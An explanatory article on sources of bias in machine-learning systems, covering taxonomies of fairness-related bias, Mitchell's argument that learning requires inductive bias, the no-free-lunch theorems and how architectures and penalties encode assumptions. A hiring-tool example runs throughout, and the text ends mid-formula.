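# Sources of bias in AI systems: modelling, training data, use, and the inductive bias that learning requires

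## What "bias" means in an AI system

Bias in an AI system is a systematic deviation from some standard, in the system's output or in its effects on people. The standard may be statistical, such as the true rate of an event in a population, or it may be a moral norm or a law. The press nearly always uses the word to criticize software for lending, policing or hiring. Engineers also use the word for assumptions they deliberately build into a system, because without any assumptions it would have no basis for predictions about cases outside its training data.

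Most of the systems in dispute rely on machine learning. Their developers collect examples and have a computer search for a decision rule that fits them, rather than writing the rule themselves.

### How a model is made

Suppose a company gets several thousand applications for a few dozen jobs. Its recruiters cannot read them all carefully, so the company commissions a tool that ranks the applicants, and the recruiters interview people from the top of the list.

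The developers begin by choosing a target, the thing that the tool will predict. The company wants good employees, but its records have no column for that. They do have columns for a supervisor's rating after the first year, the date someone left, and whether earlier recruiters said yes. The developers could use any of these to stand in for "good employee", and each could give a different ranking.

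The developers then gather features and a label for every past employee. Features are the facts from which the tool will predict, such as degrees, years of experience and earlier jobs. The label is the recorded value of the target. If the label is a supervisor's rating, the data cover only people the company hired, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

Then the developers fit a model. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, write this step as a search for

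f* = arg min over f in Ω of Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ stands for the features of person i and yᵢ for that person's label. Ω is the hypothesis space, the set of all rules the learner can express, such as all weighted sums of the features. The computer searches this set for the model, f*, which is the rule whose predictions are closest to the labels, as measured by the sum of squared errors.

A model that fits its training data well may still fail to generalise, that is, to predict correctly on cases outside that data. Developers therefore hold some data back. In a loan example from Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021), a lender has records on 1,000 people. It uses 600 to fit candidate models, 100 to choose among them, and 300 for a final test.

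Finally, people use the output. The model gives each applicant a score, perhaps between 0 and 1, and somebody has to decide who gets an interview, such as everyone above 0.7 or the top fifty. Recruiters see the score next to a CV and may or may not follow it. The new applicants may differ from the people in the records. The people the company hires this year will be in the data for the next version of the tool.

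### Bias relative to a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard and use the word neutrally. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, add that the deviation must be systematic. By this definition, a ranking tool that rates some applicants too high and others too low at random is inaccurate but not biased.

Danks and London illustrate the definition with US employment figures. When they wrote, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the shares at 10.9% and 97.3% for 2025. Women held about 47% of all jobs in March 2025, according to the Bureau's *Employed persons by occupation, sex, and age*. Measured against the whole workforce, both professions are biased, since women's share is about 36 percentage points lower in aerospace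 engineering and about 50 points higher in speech pathology.

The percentages alone do not show whether either profession is morally biased. That judgement also requires a moral standard and some knowledge of how the percentages came about. Danks and London suggest that a shortage of women may be more likely to reflect discrimination than a shortage of men, because workplaces have a history of discriminating against women and not against men. They leave open the possibility that something unfair keeps men out of speech pathology. If they are right, speech pathology has the larger statistical deviation but provides weaker evidence of moral bias.

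Suppose the company hires aerospace engineers, and women get 11% of the interviews its tool recommends. The tool shows no bias relative to the current makeup of the profession, but a great deal relative to the workforce as a whole. If a fifth of the applicants were women, it also deviates from the applicant pool. If the standard is that an applicant's sex should make no difference to the ranking, the 11% figure alone isn't enough to determine whether the tool is biased.

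Hellström and colleagues point out that the usual tests of a model have the same problem, because most of them compare predictions with labels. If the labels are the decisions of prejudiced recruiters, a tool can pass by matching them equally well for men and women, but this shows only that the tool is no more biased than the recruiters were. Whether reproducing prejudice is a fault depends on what the model is for. A model that forecasts whether a bank will accept a loan application should reproduce the bank's prejudices, because they are part of what it forecasts, but a model that advises the bank on whom to accept should not. Hellström and colleagues describe this as a choice between the world as it is and the world as it should be.

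Sometimes no system can meet every standard at once. Suppose sex carries some statistical information about the target, but the law or a moral norm forbids using it. A tool must then either violate the norm by using sex or make predictions that deviate from the statistics by ignoring it. Danks and London conclude that in such cases it is no longer clear what "unbiased" means, and they consider it equally uninformative simply to call an algorithm biased. That seems right, because a claim that a system is biased or unbiased can't be checked until someone names the standard.

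*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, uses a less neutral definition. It counts a computer system as biased only if it discriminates against people both systematically and unfairly. This excludes systematic errors that treat nobody unfairly, as well as isolated injustices. The definition is closer to ordinary speech, but people have to agree on what is fair before they can agree that a system is biased. With the neutral definition, they can measure the deviation first and argue about it afterwards.

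*A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) cites the International Organization for Standardization's definition of bias as a systematic difference in how certain objects, people or groups are treated compared with others. This definition is, if anything, too broad. It makes every ranking tool biased, since companies buy these tools to treat applicants differently.

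### Four senses of the word

An estimator is a procedure for guessing an unknown quantity from a sample, and its statistical bias is its average result minus the true value. Suppose the true average rating among the company's staff is 3.0, and an analyst draws many samples and computes an estimate from each. If the estimates average 2.8, the estimator has a bias of −0.2. A single wrong estimate doesn't establish bias, because bias is defined by the average. Statisticians sometimes prefer a biased estimator because its results on small samples may vary much less than those of an unbiased one.

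Inductive bias is a property of the learner. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the idea in 1980, and *Comparative Experiments on Disambiguating Word Senses* quotes the definition, which is in substance anything other than fit to the training examples that makes a learner choose one generalisation over another. If the developers of the ranking tool allow only weighted sums of the features, they assume, without learning it from the data, that each further year of experience adds the same amount to the score. In the formula above, they make this assumption when they choose Ω.

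Statistical and inductive bias are easy to confuse, and *How to Shift Bias* shows how they are related in a very simple case. A learner has to guess whether the answer to a question is 0 or 1. With probability s it returns a built-in answer. Otherwise it relies on the data, which lead it to the wrong answer with a small probability p. So s measures the strength of the inductive bias. If the built-in answer is correct, the learner's average guess differs from the truth by (1 − s)p. If the built-in answer is wrong, the difference is (1 − s)p + s. With p = 0.05 and s = 0.8, the statistical bias is 0.01 if the built-in answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. A strong assumption can therefore remove nearly all statistical bias or bring it close to its maximum, depending on whether the assumption is true.

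Social bias, the sense common in newspapers, means that a system treats some group of people in a way that others judge unfair. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) observes that fairness research now uses the word for every kind of unjust machine behaviour. Whether such treatment also counts as discrimination depends on the setting and the law, which a later section covers. Emory and Grossman hold that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, but a model can accurately record an unjust world. If supervisors at a company gave women the worst assignments and the women's results suffered, a model that predicts lower results for women may be correct on average about that workplace. It would have no statistical bias by that standard, but the company would still have good reason not to use it in hiring.

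In the last sense, "bias" is engineers' name for a constant in a neural network, and it has nothing to do with error or injustice. A network consists of many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and then adds the constant. *Bias in Neural Networks*, a set of teaching slides from IIT Guwahati, explains the constant with the equation of a straight line, y = mx + c. Adding c lets the line move up or down to fit the points, instead of always passing through the origin. In a toy version of the ranking tool, where the score is 2 points per year of experience plus 10, the bias is 10, which is the score of an applicant with no experience.

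### Where bias enters

Suresh and Guttag sort biases by origin because a remedy that works for one bias may fail for another. They illustrate this with two imagined colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She suspects that it was trained on too few women, so she adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker has a model that predicts from CVs which applicants would make suitable lab technicians, and it seldom picks women. He also adds more data on women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings have the same slant as the old ones.

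Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Discrimination in AI*, distinguish between bias that enters an AI system through modelling, training and usage. Modelling covers algorithmic processing bias, which comes from how the algorithm treats its input (by smoothing out irregularities in the data, for example), and algorithmic focus bias, which comes from the information that a model uses or is denied. Training covers data that carry old prejudices or misrepresent part of the population. Usage covers transfer context bias, where people use a system outside the setting it was built for, and interpretation bias, where the user misunderstands what an output means, as when a recruiter reads a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of success although it is a predicted rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

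Ferrer and colleagues took these terms from Danks and London's five sources of bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum had distinguished three kinds: preexisting bias, from society and its institutions; technical bias, from the limits of the technology; and emergent bias, which arises once people use the finished system. Suresh and Guttag list seven sources. The table compares the four schemes.

| Entry point in Ferrer and colleagues | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Danks and London | Suresh and Guttag |
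|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Technical bias | Algorithmic focus bias; algorithmic processing bias | Aggregation bias (one model for groups that need different ones); learning bias (modelling choices that widen gaps in performance) |
| Training | Preexisting bias | Training data bias | Historical bias (an unequal world, even if accurately recorded); representation bias (too few examples of some people); measurement bias (poor stand-ins for what one wants to know) |
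| Usage | Emergent bias | Transfer context bias; interpretation bias | Deployment bias (a mismatch between the intended problem and the actual use) |
| No entry of its own | No separate kind | No separate source | Evaluation bias (benchmark data unlike the people on whom the system is used) |

Suresh and Guttag themselves match preexisting bias with historical bias. Most of the other placements in the two outer schemes are based on comparing definitions, and some are arguable. For example, a designer's own prejudice is also preexisting bias, but it can enter through modelling.

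Suresh and Guttag add more names for bias and a way to see which repair could work. They write the whole process as a chain of functions. The function s draws a sample from the population, and representation bias can lie there. The functions r and t turn what one would like to know about people into features and labels that one can record, and measurement bias can lie in either. The model f maps features to labels and can contain aggregation and learning bias. The function k computes the test results, and evaluation bias can lie in k or in the data it receives. The function h turns a prediction into a decision, which is where deployment bias can lie. Historical bias lies in none of these functions, because it exists in the population before anyone draws a sample. The co-worker with the CVs had changed how the data was sampled (s), but his problem was in how the labels were recorded (t).

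The schemes differ most clearly over data from the wrong place. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car that has learned to drive only in Pittsburgh. If its makers intend it for the whole United States, it suffers from training data bias. If somebody then uses it in Britain, where people drive on the left, it suffers from transfer context bias. But if the makers had intended it for the whole world, its failure in Britain would count as training data bias, even though the car, its data and its accidents would be the same. Danks and London admit that the line between the two is a fine one.

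Suresh and Guttag classify using data that represent Boston to analyse Indianapolis as representation bias, because they compare the data with the population on which people use the system. Comparing the data with the intended use instead separates the builder's mistakes from the user's, but it also gives a vendor a motive to declare a very narrow purpose and hold the customer responsible for every failure outside it. Comparing the data with actual use removes that motive, but may hold the builder responsible for uses that nobody could have foreseen.

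Researchers also disagree on smaller points. Danks and London say focus bias can arise when developers give a model information that a law or norm forbids it to use, or withhold statistically relevant information. Ferrer and colleagues describe it as the use of objective categories to make subjective judgements, which is harder to check against a list of inputs. Danks and London also count smoothing as a bias even when it improves predictions, whereas Suresh and Guttag exclude harmless biases because they set out to list sources of harm.

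Researchers also classify the choice of target differently. Danks and London do not list it separately among their five sources of bias. Four years later, Fazelpour and Danks put it first, under "problem specification", and illustrated its effects with a university that predicts student success. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, defining success by first-year grades may count against them in admissions where using second-year grades would not. Suresh and Guttag treat the choice as part of measurement, so it falls under training in the table, although developers make it before they collect any data.

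Danks and London say that their categories overlap and may be incomplete, and Suresh and Guttag warn that theirs are not mutually exclusive. The number of types depends on how finely an author divides them. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) lists thirty, partly because it includes the extra stages in developing systems that generate text and images.

The overlap matters because different kinds of bias can produce the same data. Suppose that, in the ranking tool's data, women at the company have lower supervisor ratings than men. They may have been given worse assignments and so achieved less during the year, in which case the ratings are accurate and the bias is historical. Or they may have done equally good work that their supervisors marked down, in which case the bias is in the measurement. Both could also have happened. The ratings could be the same in all three cases, so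 someone would have to look at the workplace to find out which it was.

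## Why learning without assumptions cannot generalise

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies conclusions about things nobody has observed yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains why he rejected the two kinds of argument he considered. Logic alone cannot justify such a conclusion, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. An argument from experience is circular, because it assumes that experience is a guide. The same problem arises in machine learning, in a form precise enough to analyse by counting.

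### Mitchell's argument

Tom Mitchell made the counting argument in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. In his terms, an instance is a thing to classify, such as an applicant described by a list of features. A generalisation is a rule that matches some instances and not others, and the generalisation language is the learner's hypothesis space. The learner gets examples labelled positive or negative. A rule is consistent with them if it matches every positive example and no negative one, and the version space is the set of all consistent rules.

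A learner with no inductive bias must have a language that contains a rule for every possible set of instances, because leaving one out would be a preference that does not come from the data. It must also choose among rules only by how well they fit the examples. Let x be an instance that is not among the examples. For every consistent rule that matches x, the language contains another that matches exactly the same instances except x. This second rule is also consistent, because the two differ only on x. So the version space consists of pairs of rules that disagree about x, and exactly half of its rules match x.

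More data do not help the learner label instances it has not seen. Each new example removes half of the remaining rules, but for any unseen instance, the rules that are left can still be paired so that the two in each pair disagree only on that instance. The learner can repeat the labels it already has but has no basis for predicting any others.

Five yes-or-no features give 2⁵ = 32 possible instances. A rule either matches or does not match each instance, so the unbiased language has 2³² rules, about 4.3 billion. After 20 different examples, 2¹² = 4,096 rules are still consistent with them, and exactly half of those rules match any given unseen instance.

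Suppose the language allows only conjunctions, such as "has a degree and at least three years' experience". A conjunction can require each of the five features, require its absence or ignore it, which makes 3⁵ = 243 rules, or about one in 18 million of those in the unbiased language. A learner limited to conjunctions can generalise because it has excluded nearly all the possible rules before seeing any data. It will generalise correctly only if one of the 243 is close to the truth.

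### A case small enough to check by hand

Suppose the developers of the hiring tool record only three features: whether an applicant has a degree, has three years' experience and has taken a career break. That makes eight kinds of applicant, and the company's records cover five. Employees with a degree, experience and no career break did well. Those with only a degree, only experience, only a career break or none of the three did badly. The three missing kinds have a career break along with a degree, experience or both. Eight rules fit the records perfectly, and the table shows what each predicts for the missing kinds, where "yes" means a good employee.

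| Missing kind of applicant | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | Rule 6 | Rule 7 | Rule 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, experience, career break | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Degree, career break | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Experience, career break | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

Every row has four yeses and four noes, as Mitchell's argument implies. Of the eight rules, only rule 1, "degree, experience and no career break", and rule 5, "degree and experience", are conjunctions. Both reject the second and third kinds of applicant, so a learner restricted to conjunctions can label those. But if rule 6 were the true one, the learner would wrongly reject people with experience and a career break, and the developers could not detect the error from the records.

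The two conjunctions fit the records equally well but disagree about the applicant who has a degree, experience and a career break, so the learner needs a further assumption. If it chooses the rule with the fewest conditions, it accepts this applicant. If it chooses the rule that matches the fewest instances, it rejects everyone who has taken a career break, which will count against women if they take more career breaks than men. Mitchell's argument shows that the learner needs some inductive bias, but it gives no reason to prefer rule 1 to rule 5. The fact that all learning requires bias therefore does not justify a tool that puts women at a disadvantage.

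Mitchell still thought learning could work, and he listed possible sources of bias, including factual knowledge of the domain, the intended use of the result and a preference for simple rules. He also urged researchers to make their biases as explicit as their data.

### Two no-free-lunch theorems

Mitchell counted rules, whereas the later "no-free-lunch" theorems are about error rates. At least two different results share that name, and they are easy to confuse.

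The older result comes from Wolpert (1996), *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely speaking, if two algorithms are compared by their expected error on cases outside the training set, each does better than the other on equally many possible targets, where a target is the true relation between features and labels. In the table, whatever labels an algorithm gives the three missing kinds of applicant, it makes no errors under one of the eight rules, one error under three, two under three and three under one. Its average over the eight rules is 1.5 errors in three, which is no better than tossing a coin.

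Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, state the general result for labels that may be partly a matter of chance. Each instance has some probability of a positive label, and the average gives equal weight to every value of that probability between 0 and 1, separately for each instance. Then for every algorithm A, and every sample S that has fewer examples than there are possible instances,

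average over targets of (expected error of A(S) outside S) = 1/2

where A(S) is the rule that A produces from S. The result depends on counting all errors equally, and it may fail under other ways of scoring.

The No Free Lunch theorem also applies to methods of choosing between algorithms. In cross-validation, developers train several candidate algorithms on part of the data and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on the rest. Wolpert compared this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one that makes the most. By the theorem, as many targets favour anti-cross-validation as favour cross-validation. In a later chapter, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) concedes that it is difficult to construct a target on which anti-cross-validation wins, and hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it.

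The other theorem is in Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). Any algorithm that learns yes-or-no labels from at most half as many examples as there are possible instances has an expected error of at least 1/4 on some task, even though a perfect rule for that task exists and another algorithm would find it. This time, the error is measured over all instances, including those in the training set.

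Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia give the core of the proof. It uses twice as many instances as examples, all equally likely, with true labels set by independent coin tosses. The sample covers at most half of the instances, so a new case is missing from it at least half the time. When it is missing, the algorithm is wrong with probability 1/2 whatever it does. Its error, averaged over the coin tosses, is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so at least one labelling must give an expected error of 1/4 or more. On that task the algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalised the theorem so that a computer could check the proof.

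The proof uses the coin tosses only as a device, and the theorem itself does not average over tasks. According to a second set of UBC notes, basically the same strategy also leads to Wolpert's result when only errors outside the sample count.

Wolpert's theorem shows that all algorithms perform equally well on average, but only if every possible problem gets the same weight. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's theorem needs no weights, but it shows only that no algorithm succeeds on every problem, so some algorithms may still be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention Gordon Belot's results on predicting sequences, in which no algorithm is best because for each one there is another that does well in all the same situations and in some others.

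Equal weights are hard to defend as a description of the world. If an unseen label is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the examples were, the examples carry no information about it. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) accepts that learning is then impossible and concludes that the only chance for learning is to exclude such artificial cases.

Wolpert uses the uniform distribution over problems as a tool for proving results about other distributions, not as a description of the world. He argues that a non-uniform world need not favour anyone's preferred algorithm, because an algorithm that beats another under some distributions over problems must do correspondingly worse under the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the equal weighting from problems to distributions over problems, where Wolpert has not justified it either. They seem to be right, but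 their objection does not affect Mitchell's conclusion, because his argument uses no weighting.

### Why experience cannot supply the first bias

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that the first bias cannot come from experience. Developers might object that they learn from experience which assumptions work. If weighted sums have predicted well for other companies, for example, that looks like a good reason to use them for the next one.

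The same count works for more than two labels. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner sees the correct outputs for m of the inputs. Then exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations, and for any unseen input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each possible output. The table above shows the case n = 8, k = 2 and m = 5, where eight rules fit and four of them give each label to any unseen input.

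In their example the inputs and outputs are the numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Where does 0 go? Most people would say 0, from the rule f₁(x) = x. But 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and they are evenly divided among the 19 possible answers. One of them is

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ fits the data perfectly, and it sends 0 to 9.

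Class size alone gives no reason to prefer f₁ to f₂, because each belongs to a class of 361 rules. The class for f₁ contains the rules of the form a₁x + a₀, and the class for f₂ contains those of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. A large class is more likely to contain a rule that fits three points by luck, but this counts against f₂ only if we treat it as one of the 130,321 rules with terms up to x³.

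Ebtekar and colleagues admit that choosing that class feels like cheating, because they constructed it after looking at the data. The usual guarantees against overfitting (fitting the training data much better than new data) require a class chosen in advance. But this objection applies only to how they chose the class. Someone who had chosen the same class beforehand would predict 9, with the same guarantee as someone who had chosen straight lines beforehand.

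Their corollary applies the count to whole problems. Suppose a learner meets a series of problems and, after each one, finds out the complete correct function. Each problem can be treated as a single input whose label is one of the kⁿ possible functions, so the earlier result still applies. After any number of problems, the continuations that remain possible are evenly divided among all kⁿ functions for the next one. A vendor who had built the three-feature tool for nine companies, and knew the exact rule at each, would still face 2⁸ = 256 possible rules at the tenth, even if all nine companies had the same rule.

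Perhaps people's sense of what is plausible comes from evolution rather than from their own experience. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea with an infinite population of imaginary creatures, each born with a fixed function on the 19 numbers. Every day brings one number, and only the creatures whose function returns that same number survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those three. If the first generation contains every function in equal proportion, only one survivor in 19 is right about a new number on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection prepares the creatures for new numbers only if suitable functions were already more common in the first generation.

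Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution started from an uneven distribution, because molecules form simple computing machinery more readily than complicated ones. They also defend a general preference for short programs, in the form of an idealised method called Solomonoff induction.

The vendor's confidence about the tenth company depends on an assumption that it resembles the other nine, which their records alone cannot establish. This is true even if the 288 quintillion functions are not equally likely, since the counts are not probabilities, and the vendor may still have learned something useful from the nine companies.

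### The objection from real data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, object that the theorem has little to do with the problems people actually face. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that produces the data. Data drawn uniformly at random almost never have a short program. At most one in 512 bit strings of a given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

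The labels in real datasets do not appear to be uniformly random. Goldblum and colleagues used trained classifiers to compress the labels of several tables of data and two standard collections of small photographs. This works because someone who has the inputs and a good classifier needs only a little extra information to recover the labels. Most of the labels took up far less space than a plain list would, which would be extremely unlikely if they were uniformly random.

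They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random and the dataset is large enough, then with high probability no classifier of limited size does appreciably better than chance, even on its own training data. A classifier that did could be used to compress the labels, and random labels generally cannot be compressed.

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether neural networks have biases that suit such structured data. In one experiment, they turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks into an image, with one feature per pixel. They then trained small convolutional networks on these images. Such networks are designed for photographs and rely on neighbouring pixels being related. The networks still predicted well on new rows, although neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated. They also calculated an upper limit on the error from how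 far each trained network could be compressed, and this limit was close to the measured error.

Another experiment used number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas. The language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas. GPT-3 could have acquired this preference from its training on an enormous amount of text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights. The networks generated strings of ten binary symbols, and the researchers measured each string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it through repetition. The string 0000000000 has complexity 1, and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The untrained networks produced simple strings exponentially more often than complex ones, and the preference was even stronger in trained versions.

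Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems should play no part in discussions of how to build models. They particularly reject the common inference that every problem needs a specially designed learner. The image experiment is good evidence against that inference, and so is the spread of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to images, audio and physical data. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) attributes the transformer's success to biases that match the structure of the problems people care about, though it notes that this success can look like the discovery of a learner free of bias.

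Goldblum and colleagues recommend flexible models with a mild preference for simple solutions, which is itself an inductive bias. They do not claim that a learner could do without one, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it could. Their GPT-2 result supports Mitchell's position, because the untrained networks had seen no data, so their preference for repetition must have come from the design of the network and the way its initial weights were set.

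In a direct reply to this paper, Ebtekar and colleagues accept that real data have simple structure, but ask what that simplicity is relative to and why we should expect it to continue. Every dataset anyone has compressed is from the past, and by their corollary past problems do not determine the next one. Expecting the next dataset to be compressible too is therefore an assumption about the world. Even if the assumption is true, it may not be enough to select a prediction. In the example with 19 numbers, f₂ also has a short formula, so knowing that the true function has one would not rule out f₂.

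The reply works as a philosophical argument, but it gives a developer little reason to change anything, because everyone who plans for tomorrow makes a similar assumption. It matters more when people argue about who is responsible for a prediction. A vendor who defends a ranking as just "what the data show" has left out the assumptions that turned the data into a ranking. Those assumptions matter most for applicants unlike anyone in the records, such as those in the table with career breaks.

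### Guarantees relative to a hypothesis space

Many standard learning methods need a hypothesis space as well as data. For example, the formula for fitting a model in the previous section cannot produce anything until somebody specifies Ω. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore think one should ask how well a method performs relative to the Ω that its users have chosen. They think that people who infer that any choice between algorithms is arbitrary, because no algorithm is best without assumptions, are picturing a learning algorithm as taking in only data.

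For some methods learning theory has a definite answer. Take yes-or-no labels and a finite Ω, and let the method pick the rule in Ω that makes the fewest errors on n training examples. Its expected error on new cases then exceeds that of the best rule in Ω by at most

√(ln|Ω| / 2n)

where |Ω| is the number of rules. This holds whatever the true relation between features and labels.

Suppose the hiring tool has 20 yes-or-no features and 600 training records. There are 3²⁰ conjunctions, about 3.5 billion, and the formula gives 0.135. On average, the chosen conjunction's error rate will be at most 13.5 percentage points above that of the best one. If Ω instead contains every possible rule, |Ω| is 2 to the power of 1,048,576, and the formula gives about 25. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 25 guarantees nothing about the chosen rule.

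The guarantee for conjunctions covers only how close the learned rule comes to the best conjunction, which may itself be wrong 45% of the time. In that case the guarantee is of little use. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe a trade-off in which a smaller hypothesis space gives a stronger guarantee but is more likely to leave out every good rule. The theory formally covers the strength of the guarantee, but judging whether the space contains a good rule depends on what the developers know, or are willing to assume, about the subject.

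A relative guarantee still distinguishes sensible methods from perverse ones. By the same mathematics, a method that picks the rule with the most training errors will approach the worst rule in Ω. This appears to contradict Wolpert's theorem, under which sensible and perverse methods do equally well on average. One proposed explanation is that Wolpert leaves training cases out of the error count while the guarantee includes them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this difference is often too small to matter. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely and fewer than a million examples, the expected error rates with and without the training cases differ by less than about one in a million.

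Their own explanation is that, when the guarantee is tight, Wolpert's equal weighting makes every rule in Ω wrong about half the time, so finding the best rule is no more useful than finding the worst.

Wolpert does not accept that such guarantees justify preferring one method on unseen cases. The guarantees average over the datasets that a fixed true relation might have produced, whereas a developer has one dataset and does not know the relation. In Wolpert's view, applying the guarantees to the developer's situation requires a probability distribution over possible relations, which is a further assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald deny that anyone needs such a distribution and doubt that it is clear what it would mean for the universe to have one. This disagreement is part of a long-standing dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians, which the theorems do not resolve.

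The guarantee also assumes that training cases and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. When it holds, held-back data are very informative. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a developer used 20,000 held-back cases to choose among 100 million models, the chosen model's error on new cases would, with more than 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those 20,000. But if the company starts recruiting in a different city, the assumption may fail, in which case the test on old records will no longer show how the tool performs on new applicants.

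Hume thought that all reasoning from experience relied on a single principle, that nature is uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who objected that every such inference may need some assumption without all of them needing the same one. The hiring tool depends on assumptions narrower than the uniformity of nature, such as that supervisors will keep rating people as they did before, and that experience counts for about as much in one department as in another. People who know the company can dispute those assumptions and look for evidence. That evidence will rest on further assumptions, so Hume's problem remains, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge.

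They also acknowledge that their separation of method from hypothesis space does not work well for deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Such networks usually have so many weights that they can represent practically any function, so using one as the hypothesis space rules out very few functions. Much of the inductive bias must then come from the training procedure, which selects one rule among the many that fit the data.

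## Where inductive biases lie in real learners, and whether simplicity justifies them

An inductive bias can be a restriction or a preference. A restriction makes some rules impossible to express, as when a learner can use only conjunctions. A preference leaves every rule available but favours some over others that fit the data equally well. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, similarly distinguished representational bias, which fixes the set of rules a learner can search, from procedural bias, which fixes the order of the search. When the bias is wrong, more data can overcome a preference but not a restriction, because the learner still cannot express the rules that the restriction excludes.

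### One training case, many predictions

Suppose the hiring company has kept only one record, of an employee with one degree, two years' experience and a rating of 5. The tool scores people by a weighted sum, w₁ times the number of degrees plus w₂ times the years of experience. The record then gives one equation:

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

Infinitely many pairs of weights solve it, including (1, 2) and (5, 0). An applicant with a degree and no experience, whose features are (1, 0), scores 1 under the weights (1, 2) and 5 under (5, 0). Both pairs fit the record equally well, so the applicant's score depends on choices the developers make elsewhere.

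One such choice is how to represent the input. If the developers record degrees and leave out experience, the equation becomes w₁ = 5 and the applicant scores 5. In an example from Gordon and desJardins, a learner has to work out which toy blocks are stable on a table. Its data are a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. A learner that describes blocks by size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable, while one that describes them by shape will conclude that cubes are. Both rules fit the data, but the first wrongly predicts that a small blue sphere is stable.

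The hypothesis space is the clearest case of a restriction. Developers could loosen the weighted sum, which counts every year of experience equally, by adding powers of the number of years, but a formula with many powers can fit the random variation in the data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows that a preference can replace the restriction. Wilson compared polynomials up to x², polynomials up to x¹⁵, and polynomials up to x¹⁵ with a penalty on each weight that grew with the power. If the penalty doubles with each power, a weight of 1 incurs a penalty of 2 on x and 32,768 on x¹⁵. On three target curves of varying complexity, the penalised version did at least as well as the others, whatever the amount of data.

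The number of adjustable weights is a poor guide to the size of a hypothesis space. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable number, α, but can reproduce every yes-or-no labelling of certain arbitrarily large sets of points.

The architecture of a neural network, the way its units connect, can also impose restrictions. If the design forces degrees and years to share one weight, then 3w = 5 and the applicant scores about 1.67. Convolutional networks also share weights. A layer that connects each of the 1,024 pixels in a small black-and-white image to each of 1,024 units has about a million weights, while a convolution that slides one 3-by-3 pattern across the same image has nine weights. The convolution can combine only neighbouring pixels, and it responds to a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

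Developers could turn this restriction into a preference by keeping all the weights and penalising departures from the convolutional pattern. Wilson reports that a method of this type, residual pathway priors, often did as well as networks with an exact symmetry built in, and did much better than them when the data had only an approximate symmetry.

Attention, the main component of transformers, builds in fewer assumptions than convolution. Each position in the input takes a weighted average of information from all positions, with weights that depend on their content, so the layer does not favour nearby positions by design. Yet trained image transformers can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks do. These networks lose some of the consistency that convolution guarantees in theory, because coarse sampling inside them distorts the image.

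Penalty terms state a preference openly. Suppose the developers minimise

(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² + w₁² + w₂²

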